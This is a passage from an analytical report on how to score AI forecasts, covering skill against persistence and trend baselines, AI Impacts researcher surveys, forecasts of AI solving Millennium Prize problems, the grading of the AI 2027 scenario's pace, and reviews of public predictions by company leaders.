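An early tally still provides evidence if the scorer knows how many forecasts should have been passed by then. In the example above, if 20 forecasts rather than the expected two had been passed after one year, chance would be an unlikely explanation unless the records all rose for the same reason. The FrontierMath record passed a forecast for the end of 2030 within about 15 months, which is far too early to be an artifact of the tally. But FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon largely reflect the same models, so the three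 results together provide little more evidence than one.

A cleaner method is to score forecasts only when their target dates arrive, whichever way they seem to be going. Todd reports that most panellists expected Americans to be using generative AI in 4% of work hours by the end of 2025, and that the outcome was 5.7%. Panellists had seen a starting value of 2%, so a forecast of 4% has a skill of 0.54 against persistence. The researchers who produced that value later revised it to a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and using the midpoint of 4.1% lowers the skill to −0.06 (own calculation). The forecast was too low either way, but whether it beat persistence depends on a revision that panellists could not have known about.

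The panel's overestimates, if there are any, may be in questions about how fast people adopt AI. Driverless cars provided about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. The median expert expected 7% in 2027 and the median superforecaster 2%. The next table applies the panel's scoring rule to two possible outcomes, averaging the penalties for the three percentiles. It treats the median of each group's answers at each percentile as that group's forecast (own calculation):

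| Share of trips in 2027 | Experts (2.3%, 7%, 15%) | Superforecasters (1%, 2%, 4.2%) | Persistence (0.27%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.7 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 3.5 | 4.9 |

The superforecasters will beat the experts if the share is below about 5.5%, and the experts will lose even to a persistence forecast if it is below about 3.5%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster explains his figure of 2.2% for 2027 by assuming that the share roughly doubles each year, which gives 17.3% in 2030. The median expert expected 20% in 2030, so the two disagree much more about 2027 than about 2030. The median superforecaster expected only 8% in 2030, so the two groups still differ widely about that year.

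### Revenue depends on the accounting

A revenue forecast can also look exceeded when it has not been. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and that the total had reached $100 billion by July. But annualized revenue is based on a single month's sales, so unlike a record score, it can fall before December.

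Companies can also count sales differently. When a customer buys access to a model through a partner, such as a cloud computing company, the developer can count the full sale or only its own share. Suppose OpenAI's annualized revenue in September 2026 was $70 billion counting partner sales in full, and $50 billion counting only its share of them.

That $20 billion difference would be twice the margin by which the July total exceeded the superforecasters' median. If the July total counted OpenAI's partner sales in full, and they made a similar difference, counting only its own share would bring the total below $90 billion. Todd puts Anthropic's revenue at about $65 billion in September. If that figure also counts partner sales in full, there are three possible totals for the month:

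| How sales through partners count | Combined revenue | Compared with the $90 billion forecast |
|---|---|---|
| In full for both companies | $135 billion | 1.5 times |
| In full for Anthropic only | $115 billion | 1.3 times |
| Developer's share only, for both | Below $115 billion | Unknown |

On a logarithmic scale, the forecast's error is 40% smaller against the second total than against the first (own calculation). But the second total mixes two accounting methods, so a scorer should prefer either of the others. Using one method for the baseline and the other for the outcome also distorts growth, because a change in accounting then looks like a change in sales. Forecasters therefore need to specify the accounting method for revenue, just as they need to specify the test version for a benchmark.

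### The skill curves the panel could provide

The panel's most valuable results are still to come. Many of its questions have targets in 2026, 2027 and 2030, and the wave dates fix the lead times:

| Wave | Quantity | Targets | Approximate lead times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, summer 2025 | FrontierMath record | End of 2025, 2027 and 2030 | 6 months, 2.5 and 5.5 years |
| 4, late 2025 | Capacity of the largest data centres | 2026, 2027 and 2030 | 1, 2 and 5 years |
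| 4, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro record | 2026 and 2030 | 1 and 5 years |
| 8, spring 2026 | METR's 80% time horizon | End of 2026 | 8 months |

A scorer could use such forecasts to plot skill against lead time, with one curve measured against persistence and another against a trend. Experts, superforecasters and the public answer the same questions in the same weeks, so each group could have its own pair of curves. Benchmark records, data centres and AI adoption should also have separate curves, since forecasters may be too cautious about one and too optimistic about another.

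Asking the same question repeatedly would allow a stricter comparison. If panellists answered a question about the end of 2027 in the summers of 2025, 2026 and 2027, the lead time would shrink from 30 months to 18 and then 6 while the outcome stayed the same. This design could separate the effect of lead time from that of the mix of questions, which was not possible with Grilo's Metaculus figures. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that repeated surveys may also help identify which experts update most appropriately on new evidence.

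Measuring how well forecasters update their forecasts requires the same people to keep answering. The number of experts who completed a survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, but only by another 4% in the third. The institute could match 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both the first and eighth waves. Both times, they answered a question about how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies, on a scale where credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The institute considers the question too subjective to settle, so nobody will be able to say which group updated better.

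Benchmarks with a ceiling will distort the skill curves. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the experts' skill against persistence is at most 0.16 for 2026 but at least 0.28 for 2030, so it will appear to rise with lead time. The experts forecast a higher score for 2030 than for 2026, and the record rose so early that the higher forecast was bound to be closer. The rise therefore does not reflect greater foresight about 2030. FrontierMath scores have little room left below 100%, so the targets for 2027 and 2030 will have almost the same outcome.

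The small number of target years limits the curves even more. The five-year point would depend on 2030 alone, however many questions it covered, and one unusually fast or slow year of AI progress could raise or lower it for every group at once. Adding panellists would not help, so the institute would need to keep asking five-year questions in later waves, with targets in 2031, 2032 and beyond.

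## Researcher surveys and the Millennium Prize problems

Many forecasts about AI reach decades ahead, well past the expert panel's 2030 targets. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some of them from the early days of computing. More than a third predicted it would arrive 15 to 25 years later. Someone who predicted in 1965 that it would take about 20 years had been wrong for decades by 2012. But few such predictions included probabilities, and people who choose to publish a date for human-level AI may have different views from their colleagues.

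Surveys that put the same questions to a whole field avoid much of this. The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known series:

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Whom AI Impacts invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 | 21% | Authors at two machine learning conferences |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 17% | Half of the authors at the same two conferences |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Authors at six conferences and journals |
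| December 2024 | Over 1,000 | – | Authors at top conferences |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives the figures for 2016, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) gives those for 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts published the fourth survey in 2026.

The respondents know AI research, but most are not practised forecasters. In 2023 only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when machines would outperform people at everything. Each person answers a random selection of questions, so a milestone had as few as 24 answers in 2016 and about 250 in 2023. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defends the sampling in AI Impacts' *FAQ* but sees "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable".

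### How the wording moves the dates

AI Impacts asks about dates in two ways. Half of the respondents are given set probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and estimate how many years it will take for a milestone to have each chance of being feasible. The other half are given set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimate the chance that the milestone will be feasible within each. Set periods produce later dates, although both formats should elicit the same beliefs. In 2023, the median forecast for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people was 17 years with set probabilities and 34 years with set periods.

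A difference of that size would change anyone's score. Suppose the chance of the event is the same every year. The probability that it happens within t years is then

F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

where m is the median in years. With a median of 17 years, the chance within ten years is 33%. With 34 years, it is 18%. If the event has not happened by then, the Brier scores are 0.11 and 0.03, and if it has, they are 0.44 and 0.67 (own calculation). Random halves of the same population would get very different marks because of the form they filled in.

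Another change of wording matters even more. Some respondents estimated when machines would do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. In 2023 the median was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is presumably made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap. Questions about particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, came before the occupation question and may have made respondents think of obstacles.

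AI Impacts combines the answers by fitting a curve to each person's three points and averaging the curves. A survey's median is the year when the average curve reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. AI Impacts fits gamma distributions, which describe waiting times and cover only the future, so the median for a milestone always falls after the survey, even if AI has already reached that milestone.

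Some forecast dates pass between surveys and can then only move later, which makes it harder to interpret later dates as growing pessimism. Of 18 milestones that AI Impacts compared across the surveys, 15 had later dates in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016. The 2016 medians for winning at poker, winning the computer game Angry Birds and folding laundry had all passed before the 2022 survey began.

### Milestones and outcomes

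Many of the milestones are too vague to grade. One requires AI to handle telephone banking "without annoying customers more than humans". Others have fairly clear outcomes:

| Milestone | 2016 median | Later median | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2024–33 (2023 survey) | 2019, arguably |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2024–33 (2023 survey) | 2020 |
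| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | 2024–33 (2023 survey) | Not by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2024–33 (2023 survey) | 2025 or 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | Not asked | About 2054 (2024 survey) | 2026 or earlier |

The ranges reflect the 2023 survey, in which respondents gave all but six of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. The dates in the 2022 survey were one year later on average.

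The poker date refers to Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player poker. Winning the World Series of Poker would also take luck against thousands of entrants. The Atari date refers to Agent57, which beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard set. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports on a similar survey from 2019, cites both results. The date for the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, is an inference from other results. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the school-level Olympiad in July 2025, and by October 2026 AI had solved many problems far harder than any in the Putnam.

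### Milestones that have not arrived

The researchers' 2016 forecasts were too late by a few months, five years and about 25 years for the three milestones in the table that AI has since reached. The average of those errors suggests a large bias towards caution, but it leaves out laundry, for which the 2016 median was too early. Laundry is a censored observation because AI has not yet reached that milestone, so only a lower bound on its date is known, as with a time horizon known only to exceed 16 hours. Dropping such cases leaves only the milestones that AI reached earlier than forecast.

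An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. A survey covers 100 milestones, and each is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years. The researchers know this, so their median is ten years for every milestone and they are perfectly calibrated. A scorer who drops the milestones still to come would find the following (own calculation):

| Years since the survey | Milestones reached | Average error if the scorer drops the rest | Forecast chance of arrival by now |
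|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 7.5 years too cautious | 25% |
| 10 | 50 | 5 years too cautious | 50% |
| 15 | 75 | 2.5 years too cautious | 75% |
| 20 | 100 | 0 | 100% |

The last column shows a way to avoid this problem. The scorer picks a check date, takes from each forecast the probability that the milestone would arrive by then, and scores that probability as a yes-or-no forecast. Milestones that have not arrived by the check date count as "no", so none is excluded.

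The next table does this for the four 2016 forecasts, with a check date at the end of 2021. It again assumes the same chance every year (own calculation):

| Milestone | Chance by the end of 2021 | Reached by then | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 66% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Atari | 36% | Yes | 0.41 |
| Laundry | 50% | No | 0.25 |
| Putnam | 11% | No | 0.01 |

The Brier score is 0.20, slightly better than the 0.25 of a constant 50% forecast. Four milestones are too few to establish skill, but the forecasts no longer appear hugely biased when scored this way.

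The choice of check date still matters. At the end of 2021 the Putnam forecast was the best of the four. By the end of 2026 its probability had risen to only 20%, and since AI had reached the milestone, its squared error was 0.65. A scorer should therefore fix the check dates in advance, or use all of them:

∫ (F(t) − H(t))² dt, from the survey date to today

H(t) is 0 before the milestone arrives and 1 afterwards. The score is the CRPS for a date, cut off at the present. It grows as time passes, so it compares forecasts fairly only over the same period.

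Even a correct scoring method may be of little use for judging forecasts of distant events. The 2016 survey gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2025. They did not, so the forecast's Brier score is 0.01. Forecasts of 1% and 20% would have scored 0.0001 and 0.04. All three scores look excellent, but we can't use them to judge whether the survey's median of 2061 was sensible.

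### A Millennium Prize problem as the date approached

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven mathematical problems. Over the next 25 years, mathematicians solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. In September 2026, according to Todd, AI solved another, the Navier–Stokes problem, which is to determine whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. In November a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

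Several groups had forecast such an event at different lead times. In October 2023, about 35 months before it happened, AI Impacts first asked researchers when they expected one, and it asked again in December 2024, 21 months before. In the later survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in about 2054. That was 28 years too late, and the actual wait was about a seventeenth of the expected one.

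The survey's target was easier than solving a Millennium problem. Under wording that AI Impacts introduced in 2023, AI must solve one problem from a list "without more input from humans". The Millennium problems are only one example of such a list. AI Impacts also counts a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to. If a laboratory solved the problem in September 2026, the task was arguably feasible by September 2025, nine months after the survey.

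The expert panel made its forecasts in 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the experts put the probability of a Millennium problem being solved with AI by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

Todd gave a 7% chance that it would happen by December 2027. He says he had not expected AI to master the FrontierMath benchmark so quickly, and had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original insights. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". The forecast can't be compared with the others on a Brier score unless Schmidt attached a probability to it.

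The last forecast was made within about three months of the result. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year.

### Whether the forecasts improved

These forecasts have different end dates, so comparing them requires a common check date. The table uses the end of 2026 and assumes that each forecaster saw the same chance in every year. It also assumes that the panel answered in mid-2025, that Todd made his forecast when he joined the panel in August 2025, and that the last group answered in mid-July 2026 (own calculation):

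| Forecast | Stated | Implied chance per year | Chance by the end of 2026 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, December 2024 | 50% by about 2054 | 2% | 5% | 0.91 |
| Panel, lower quartile | 30% by 2040 | 2% | 3% | 0.93 |
| Panel, upper quartile | 81% by 2040 | 10% | 15% | 0.73 |
| Todd | 7% by the end of 2027 | 3% | 4% | 0.92 |
| Top forecasters, summer 2026 | 5% by the end of 2026 | 11% | 5% | 0.90 |

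The forecasts' Brier scores hardly improved. The top forecasters scored about as well a few months before the event as the surveyed researchers had 21 months before it. The most optimistic quarter of the panel scored best, with forecasts made about a year before the event.

But the top forecasters gave a 5% chance for a period of only five and a half months, while the researchers had in effect given 5% for two years. The forecasters' implied chance per year was about five times as high, which was more accurate but still much too low.

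Assuming a constant yearly chance also makes the early forecasts look better than they were. Researchers who expected AI to solve such a problem in 2054 probably thought the chance was very low in 2025 and would rise later. A gamma curve with the same median and a rising yearly chance (shape parameter 2) gives only 0.6% by the end of 2026. The forecast probability of what happened would then rise eightfold, from 0.6% to 5%, but the Brier score would fall only from 0.99 to 0.90, because it differs little between small probabilities.

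Naive baselines did no better. A persistence forecast has a Brier score of 1, so the top forecasters' skill against it is 0.10. Mathematicians had solved one Millennium problem in about 26 years, or 4% a year. That rate implies a 2% chance for the rest of 2026 and a Brier score of 0.97, and the top forecasters' skill against this baseline is about 0.07 (own calculation). AI had solved none of these problems before September, so there was no trend to extend. Benchmark scores were rising, but nobody had a tested way to convert a FrontierMath score into the chance that AI would solve a famous problem.

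The sequence also mixes answers from different people to different questions. Surveyed researchers, panellists and professional forecasters might have disagreed even if they had answered on the same day.

### How much one surprise can show

A 5% forecast is not necessarily wrong when the event happens. If calibrated forecasters make 20 independent 5% forecasts, the chance that at least one of the events happens is 64% (own calculation). Writers also pick out the surprises afterwards. People discuss the Millennium forecasts because AI solved a problem, and nobody reviews the 5% forecasts of events that did not happen.

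The event is better evidence about which forecasters to trust. The upper quartile of the panel in effect gave it more than four times the probability that the lower quartile did. Someone who had considered both equally credible should now favour the upper quartile by about four to one, though a single lucky guess could also produce a shift that large.

The five rows of the table all concern the same event, so they don't count as five separate failures. The Riemann hypothesis, the early Olympiad gold and the rapid rise on FrontierMath add little independent evidence, because the same improvement in AI's mathematical ability probably explains them all.

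Alexander nonetheless sees a pattern. He writes that the best AI forecasters now match or beat top humans on ordinary questions, but that both have underestimated AI progress every year. Some experts he spoke to doubt that there is anything to explain. A fair test would assign probabilities in advance to many unlikely AI events, chosen to be as unrelated as possible. If three out of ten independent 5% forecasts came true, chance would be a poor explanation, because calibrated forecasters would see three or more come true only about 1% of the time (own calculation).

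## The AI 2027 scenario and collections of public predictions

Many of the best-known forecasts about AI appear without probabilities in scenarios, interviews and social media posts. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published the most detailed scenario, *AI 2027*, in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds superhuman AI by the end of 2027. They wrote that their goal was predictive accuracy, and they included enough dates and numbers for others to check the scenario.

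For 2025 and 2026, *AI 2027* mostly extends straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. In the scenario, AI then begins to speed up AI research. An AI that outperforms the best human coder arrives in March 2027, one that outperforms the best AI researcher in August, and superintelligence in December. *AI 2027* says the 2027 part could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster.

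### Right event, wrong date

Suppose a forecaster predicts 10 mm of rain between 3 and 4 pm, and the storm brings 10 mm between 6 and 7 pm. Hour-by-hour scoring counts an error of 10 mm for each of the two hours, 20 mm in total. Someone who forecast a dry day has an error of only 10 mm, despite giving no warning of the storm. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. One remedy is to match the forecast storm with the real one and measure how far apart they were.

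Scorecards for single years have the same problem. If a forecaster predicts a chip embargo in 2025 and it comes in 2026, she gets a false alarm for the first year and a miss for the second. Timing errors lower her score less when she predicts milestones, because AI systems that reach them usually don't lose the ability. If she expects a milestone in March and it is reached in August, she is wrong for five months and right from then on.

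*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, measures displacement in time. It gives each quantity a pace multiplier, which is 1 if progress matches the scenario and 0.5 if it is half as fast. For example, OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario has valuations of $500 billion in June, and OpenAI's reached that level in October. The increase took six months instead of two, a pace of about 0.33 (own calculation).

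For a quantity that rises steadily, the pace p also gives the skill against persistence. If the scenario has a rise of f and the actual rise is pf, the scenario's error is f − pf and persistence's error is pf. When p is 1 or less, the skill is therefore

skill = 1 − (f − pf)/pf = 2 − 1/p

If progress runs at 65% of the forecast pace, the skill is 0.46. At half the forecast pace the skill is zero, and at any slower pace a forecast of no change would have been better. If progress is faster than forecast, the skill is 1/p, where p is the actual pace divided by the forecast pace.

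### The grades for 2025

In February 2026 AI Futures Project put the overall pace at about 65%. The components varied widely:

| Quantity | Scenario | Outcome | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | 0.19 (own calculation) |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly above 1 |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | 0.33 (own calculation) |
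| METR's 80% time horizon, corrected curve | – | – | 1.04 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, curve first shown | – | – | 0.66 |

The starting value of 72% may explain part of the slow progress on SWE-bench Verified. It matches the o3 score that AI Digest's survey excluded, and under the survey's rules the record at the end of 2024 was 62%. Measured from 62%, the pace is 0.54 (own calculation). This is an upper limit because some of the rise may have come before April.

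The time horizon has two grades because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. AI Futures Project graded progress at 0.66 against the published curve and at 1.04 against a central run of its model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Weather centres score the forecast they issued, and by that standard 0.66 is the right grade, though 1.04 is still useful for judging the model.

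The hardest component to grade is uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research. It was behind schedule mainly because the starting estimate in AI 2027 was too high. After the scenario was published, a METR trial found that early-2025 tools had slowed experienced programmers down. In a comment on the grading, AI Futures Project wrote that its uplift estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. Uplift had risen a good deal during the year, but from a lower level than first estimated.

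The overall figure also depends on the weights. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging all 15 equally gives a pace of 75%, and their median is 84%. The AI Futures Project thought computing power was a poor guide to ability, so it averaged the categories instead, which gives a lower pace of 58–66%.

The AI Futures Project found most of the scenario's qualitative predictions on schedule, though it admits some were easy. One passage, on how companies write rules for their models, was already true when the scenario was published. The scenario was clearly wrong to give OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, since the real gap between the top US companies was at most two months.

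*Checking in on AI-2027*, an earlier and more favorable check, concluded that essentially every prediction for August 2025 had come true by the end of September. That is hard to reconcile with the record on SWE-bench Verified, which was still only 80.9% at the end of the year.

### What a constant pace implies

If the pace p stays constant, then t months after publication the world is (1 − p)t months behind the scenario. An event that the scenario places t months after publication arrives t/p − t months late. The second figure is larger because the delay keeps growing until the event happens (own calculation):

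| Pace | Behind after 9 months | Behind after 24 months | Delay of an event set for month 9 | Delay of an event set for month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 3.2 months | 8.4 months | 4.8 months | 12.9 months |
| 75% | 2.3 months | 6.0 months | 3.0 months | 8.0 months |
| 90% | 0.9 months | 2.4 months | 1.0 month | 2.7 months |

Month 9 is the end of 2025, and the superhuman coder arrives around month 24. AI Futures Project made the same calculation and found that progress at 65% of the scenario's pace would move its 2027 events to between late 2027 and mid-2029. It then delayed them by most of another year because it expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

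The calculation assumes that one ratio holds throughout, even though progress in the scenario speeds up in 2027. The delay would stop growing if the feedback from AI to AI research started late but then ran as described, and it would grow without limit if the feedback never became strong. Data from 2025 can't distinguish these cases, because the feedback was supposed to come later.

The estimate had risen by August 2026, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70–90%, depending on the metrics and the averaging, and used 75% for projections. If the pace was 65% up to the end of 2025 and 75% over the whole period to mid-August 2026, it must have averaged about 87% from January to mid-August 2026 (own calculation).

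Part of the rise may be because AI Futures Project stopped grading the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating the current pace, but a verification record has to include them. The update also reported new misses. China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, although the scenario has this happening in mid-2026, and the largest error was in the prediction for a survey measure of public attention to AI.

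In November, the authors moved one component, AI's effect on research, from behind schedule to ahead of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, which would put the component five months ahead of the scenario. At a constant 65% pace, it would have been almost seven months behind (own calculation).

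That conclusion depends on an uncertain estimate of the speed of progress. METR would not have been surprised by any speed between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In the scenario, AI makes algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026. Since algorithms account for about half of all progress, that is a 25% speedup overall. METR's lowest figure, 1.3, implies a speedup of about 24% from AI, which would put progress in October 2026 more than half a year behind the scenario (own calculation).

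If METR's central estimate is right, it also counts against the authors' own model. Less than three months earlier, even the model's most aggressive version had assigned a probability below 4% to a speedup this large by November. That forecast would have a Brier score of at least 0.92.

### A most likely path

*AI 2027* describes a single course of events without probabilities, so it can't provide a reliability diagram.

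AI 2027 places artificial general intelligence in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that this was their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were later. Forecasts of dates usually have a long tail of late arrivals, so the mode comes before the median. In a lognormal distribution with spread σ, the chance that the event happens by the mode is Φ(−σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

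The authors' rough median for the arrival of the superhuman coder was 2028. With a median in mid-2028 and a mode in March 2027, σ is about 0.7, and the chance of arrival by the mode is 24% (own calculation). Even if the authors were perfectly calibrated, events would run behind a scenario set at the mode about three times out of four, so a pace below 1 is weak evidence that they were too optimistic.

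The AI 2027 scenario was also written one period at a time. If a writer picks the most likely length for each step, the total can be shorter than the most likely total. For example, if two independent waits are exponentially distributed, each with a mean of one year, each wait is most likely to be close to zero, but their sum is most likely to be about a year.

### The scenario against a trend

For four of the scenario's numbers, a scorer can build a trend from data that existed when it came out (own calculations):

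| | Scenario | Trend | Outcome | Skill against persistence | Skill against trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 84% | 74.5% | −3.2 | −0.1 |
| OpenAI's revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | $18 billion | About $20 billion | 0.9 | About 0 |
| Largest AI company's revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | $45 billion | About $65 billion | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 120 hours | 1.6 hours | About 8 hours so far | 0.3 | −0.7 |

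The SWE-bench trend forecast extends, on the logit scale, the rise from 55% in early December 2024 to 72% in early April 2025 for another four months. The revenue trend forecast extends the growth in OpenAI's annualized revenue, which rose 2.25-fold to $3.6 billion over the eight months to August 2024. The persistence forecast for revenue uses $6.5 billion, the combined total for OpenAI and Anthropic at the start of 2025. Errors for revenue and time horizons are logarithmic.

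The scenario shows no skill beyond the trend on the first two numbers, as expected, since its authors were extending trends. For the third, Todd compares the scenario's $38 billion with Anthropic's revenue, which may include the full value of sales through partners. The trend forecast is closer than the scenario if actual revenue is above about $41 billion.

*AI 2027* departs most from the trend on time horizon. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, extrapolates METR's measurements to estimate when a superhuman coder will arrive. Its central run reaches a horizon of about three working weeks at 80% success by the end of 2026. The trend starts from a fifth of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56-minute horizon at 50% success and doubles every seven months, the rate METR published in March 2025.

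The outcome is a fifth of the roughly 40 hours estimated for GPT-6 Astra, and newer models may have done better. But the record in early May 2026 was just over three hours, so reaching the scenario's figure required more than five doublings in less than eight months. The February grade of 1.04 came before the curve steepened, when fast and slower scenarios still looked much alike.

### Two tallies that disagree

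Collections of public predictions cover many more forecasters, but two of them reach opposite conclusions. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review on the forum LessWrong, found that predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI. In October 2026 Todd found that almost everyone had underestimated it over the previous 18 months.

The difference comes partly from whom they sampled. Taylor collected what she calls a convenience sample of notable predictions, many from social media. She notes that people who make notable near-term predictions tend to expect impressive progress. Todd mostly looked at surveys, which also include researchers, superforecasters and members of the public who would never have announced a date. He found that superforecasters and the public were the most cautious and AI experts were less so.

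Taylor graded 12 predictions about 2025. By this report's count, nine overestimated AI's abilities or the dangers they would bring, one was too cautious, one was correct and one was partly correct. The overly cautious prediction was Taylor's own, about a word puzzle. The correct one came from Gary Marcus, who said no single system would solve more than four of a set of hard tasks by the end of 2025.

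The two reviews also covered different claims. Several of Taylor's were about sweeping changes, such as AI replacing half of all white-collar jobs within six months, while Todd's are mostly about benchmark scores, revenue and mathematics. The reviews are compatible on economic effects, since Todd says most forecasters expected no large effect on growth or employment by now, and there has been none. Some benchmark forecasts were too high, though. One of Taylor's entries predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by the end of 2025, when a leading model had 37.2%. AI Digest's respondents also overestimated that year's SWE-bench Verified scores.

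Dates matter at least as much. Taylor graded only predictions whose deadlines had passed, mostly within about a year of being made. Suppose ten people each predict a different year from 1 to 10 for some event, and it happens in year 5. A reviewer who grades expired deadlines at the end of year 2 has only two predictions to grade, and both are too early. By the end of year 5, it is clear that four people were too early, one was right and five were too late. The average prediction was only half a year late, but the group would have looked uniformly too optimistic in the first review.

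Todd's review has the opposite bias because it includes forecasts for 2030 and beyond that AI has already exceeded. Checking such forecasts before their target dates can only show that they were too low.

### Company leaders

Both reviews find that company leaders were too optimistic, though Todd thinks only slightly. He suggests that readers would have done well to assume that what leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months. That range corresponds to a pace multiplier of 0.33 to 1 and, for a steadily rising quantity, a skill against persistence of −1 to 1 (own calculation). The rule is useful for adjusting a date, but its range is too wide to show that the leaders had skill.

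In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Taylor marked this false "in the relevant sense" and did not consider the number of lines of code a relevant measure. Todd's rule would have given the prediction until September 2026 to come true. Neither the rule nor a later deadline settles what Amodei meant, so two fair graders could still disagree.

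The same vagueness affects predictions by researchers. Julian Schrittwieser predicted in 2025 that models would work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours at 50% success, so by that measure his prediction came true months early. At 80% success, the longest horizon METR had reported by early May was just over three hours.

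Companies were not always too optimistic. OpenAI predicted in 2025 that AI would be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics by October 2026.

Anthropic made a bolder official forecast, expecting systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives this about a 6% chance, under its own more precise definition. The deadline has not passed, but when it does, the forecast will not have a Brier score because Anthropic gave no probability.

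Only one of the 12 predictions Taylor graded included a probability. In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, and Taylor marked the prediction wrong. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median forecast of about 2054 for AI solving a comparable problem.

If McLau's forecast is treated as one about AI in general, the ranking depends on the check date (own calculation):

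| Check date | McLau's Brier score | Surveyed researchers' Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 0.36 | Below 0.001 |
| End of 2026 | 0.16 or less | 0.91 |

The researchers' scores are based on the assumption that the chance is the same every year. McLau's second score is an upper limit, because anyone who gives a 60% chance by the end of 2025 must give at least 60% by the end of 2026. He was less than a year too early and the researchers were about 28 years too late, but a reviewer at the end of 2025 would have marked only McLau wrong.

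## How far ahead AI forecasts have shown skill

A weather centre can plot skill against lead time to see where it reaches zero, but for AI there are only scattered results, which the next table lists by lead time. Benchmark scores from the same year have causes in common, so the last column gives a rough judgement of how many independent outcomes each row represents. All the skill scores were calculated for this report, and those marked "so far" could still change.

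| Lead time | Forecast and target | Skill against persistence | Skill against another baseline | Independent outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | Top forecasters, AI solving a Millennium problem in 2026 | 0.10 | 0.07, past rate of solutions | 1 |
| 6 months | Metaculus community, 21 AI questions | – | 0.04, constant 50% | About 7 |
| 6 months | METR's long-run trend, time horizon | 0.54 | – | 1 |
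| 8 months | Expert panel, 80% time horizon | 0.49 so far | −1.6 to −0.1, trend | 1 |
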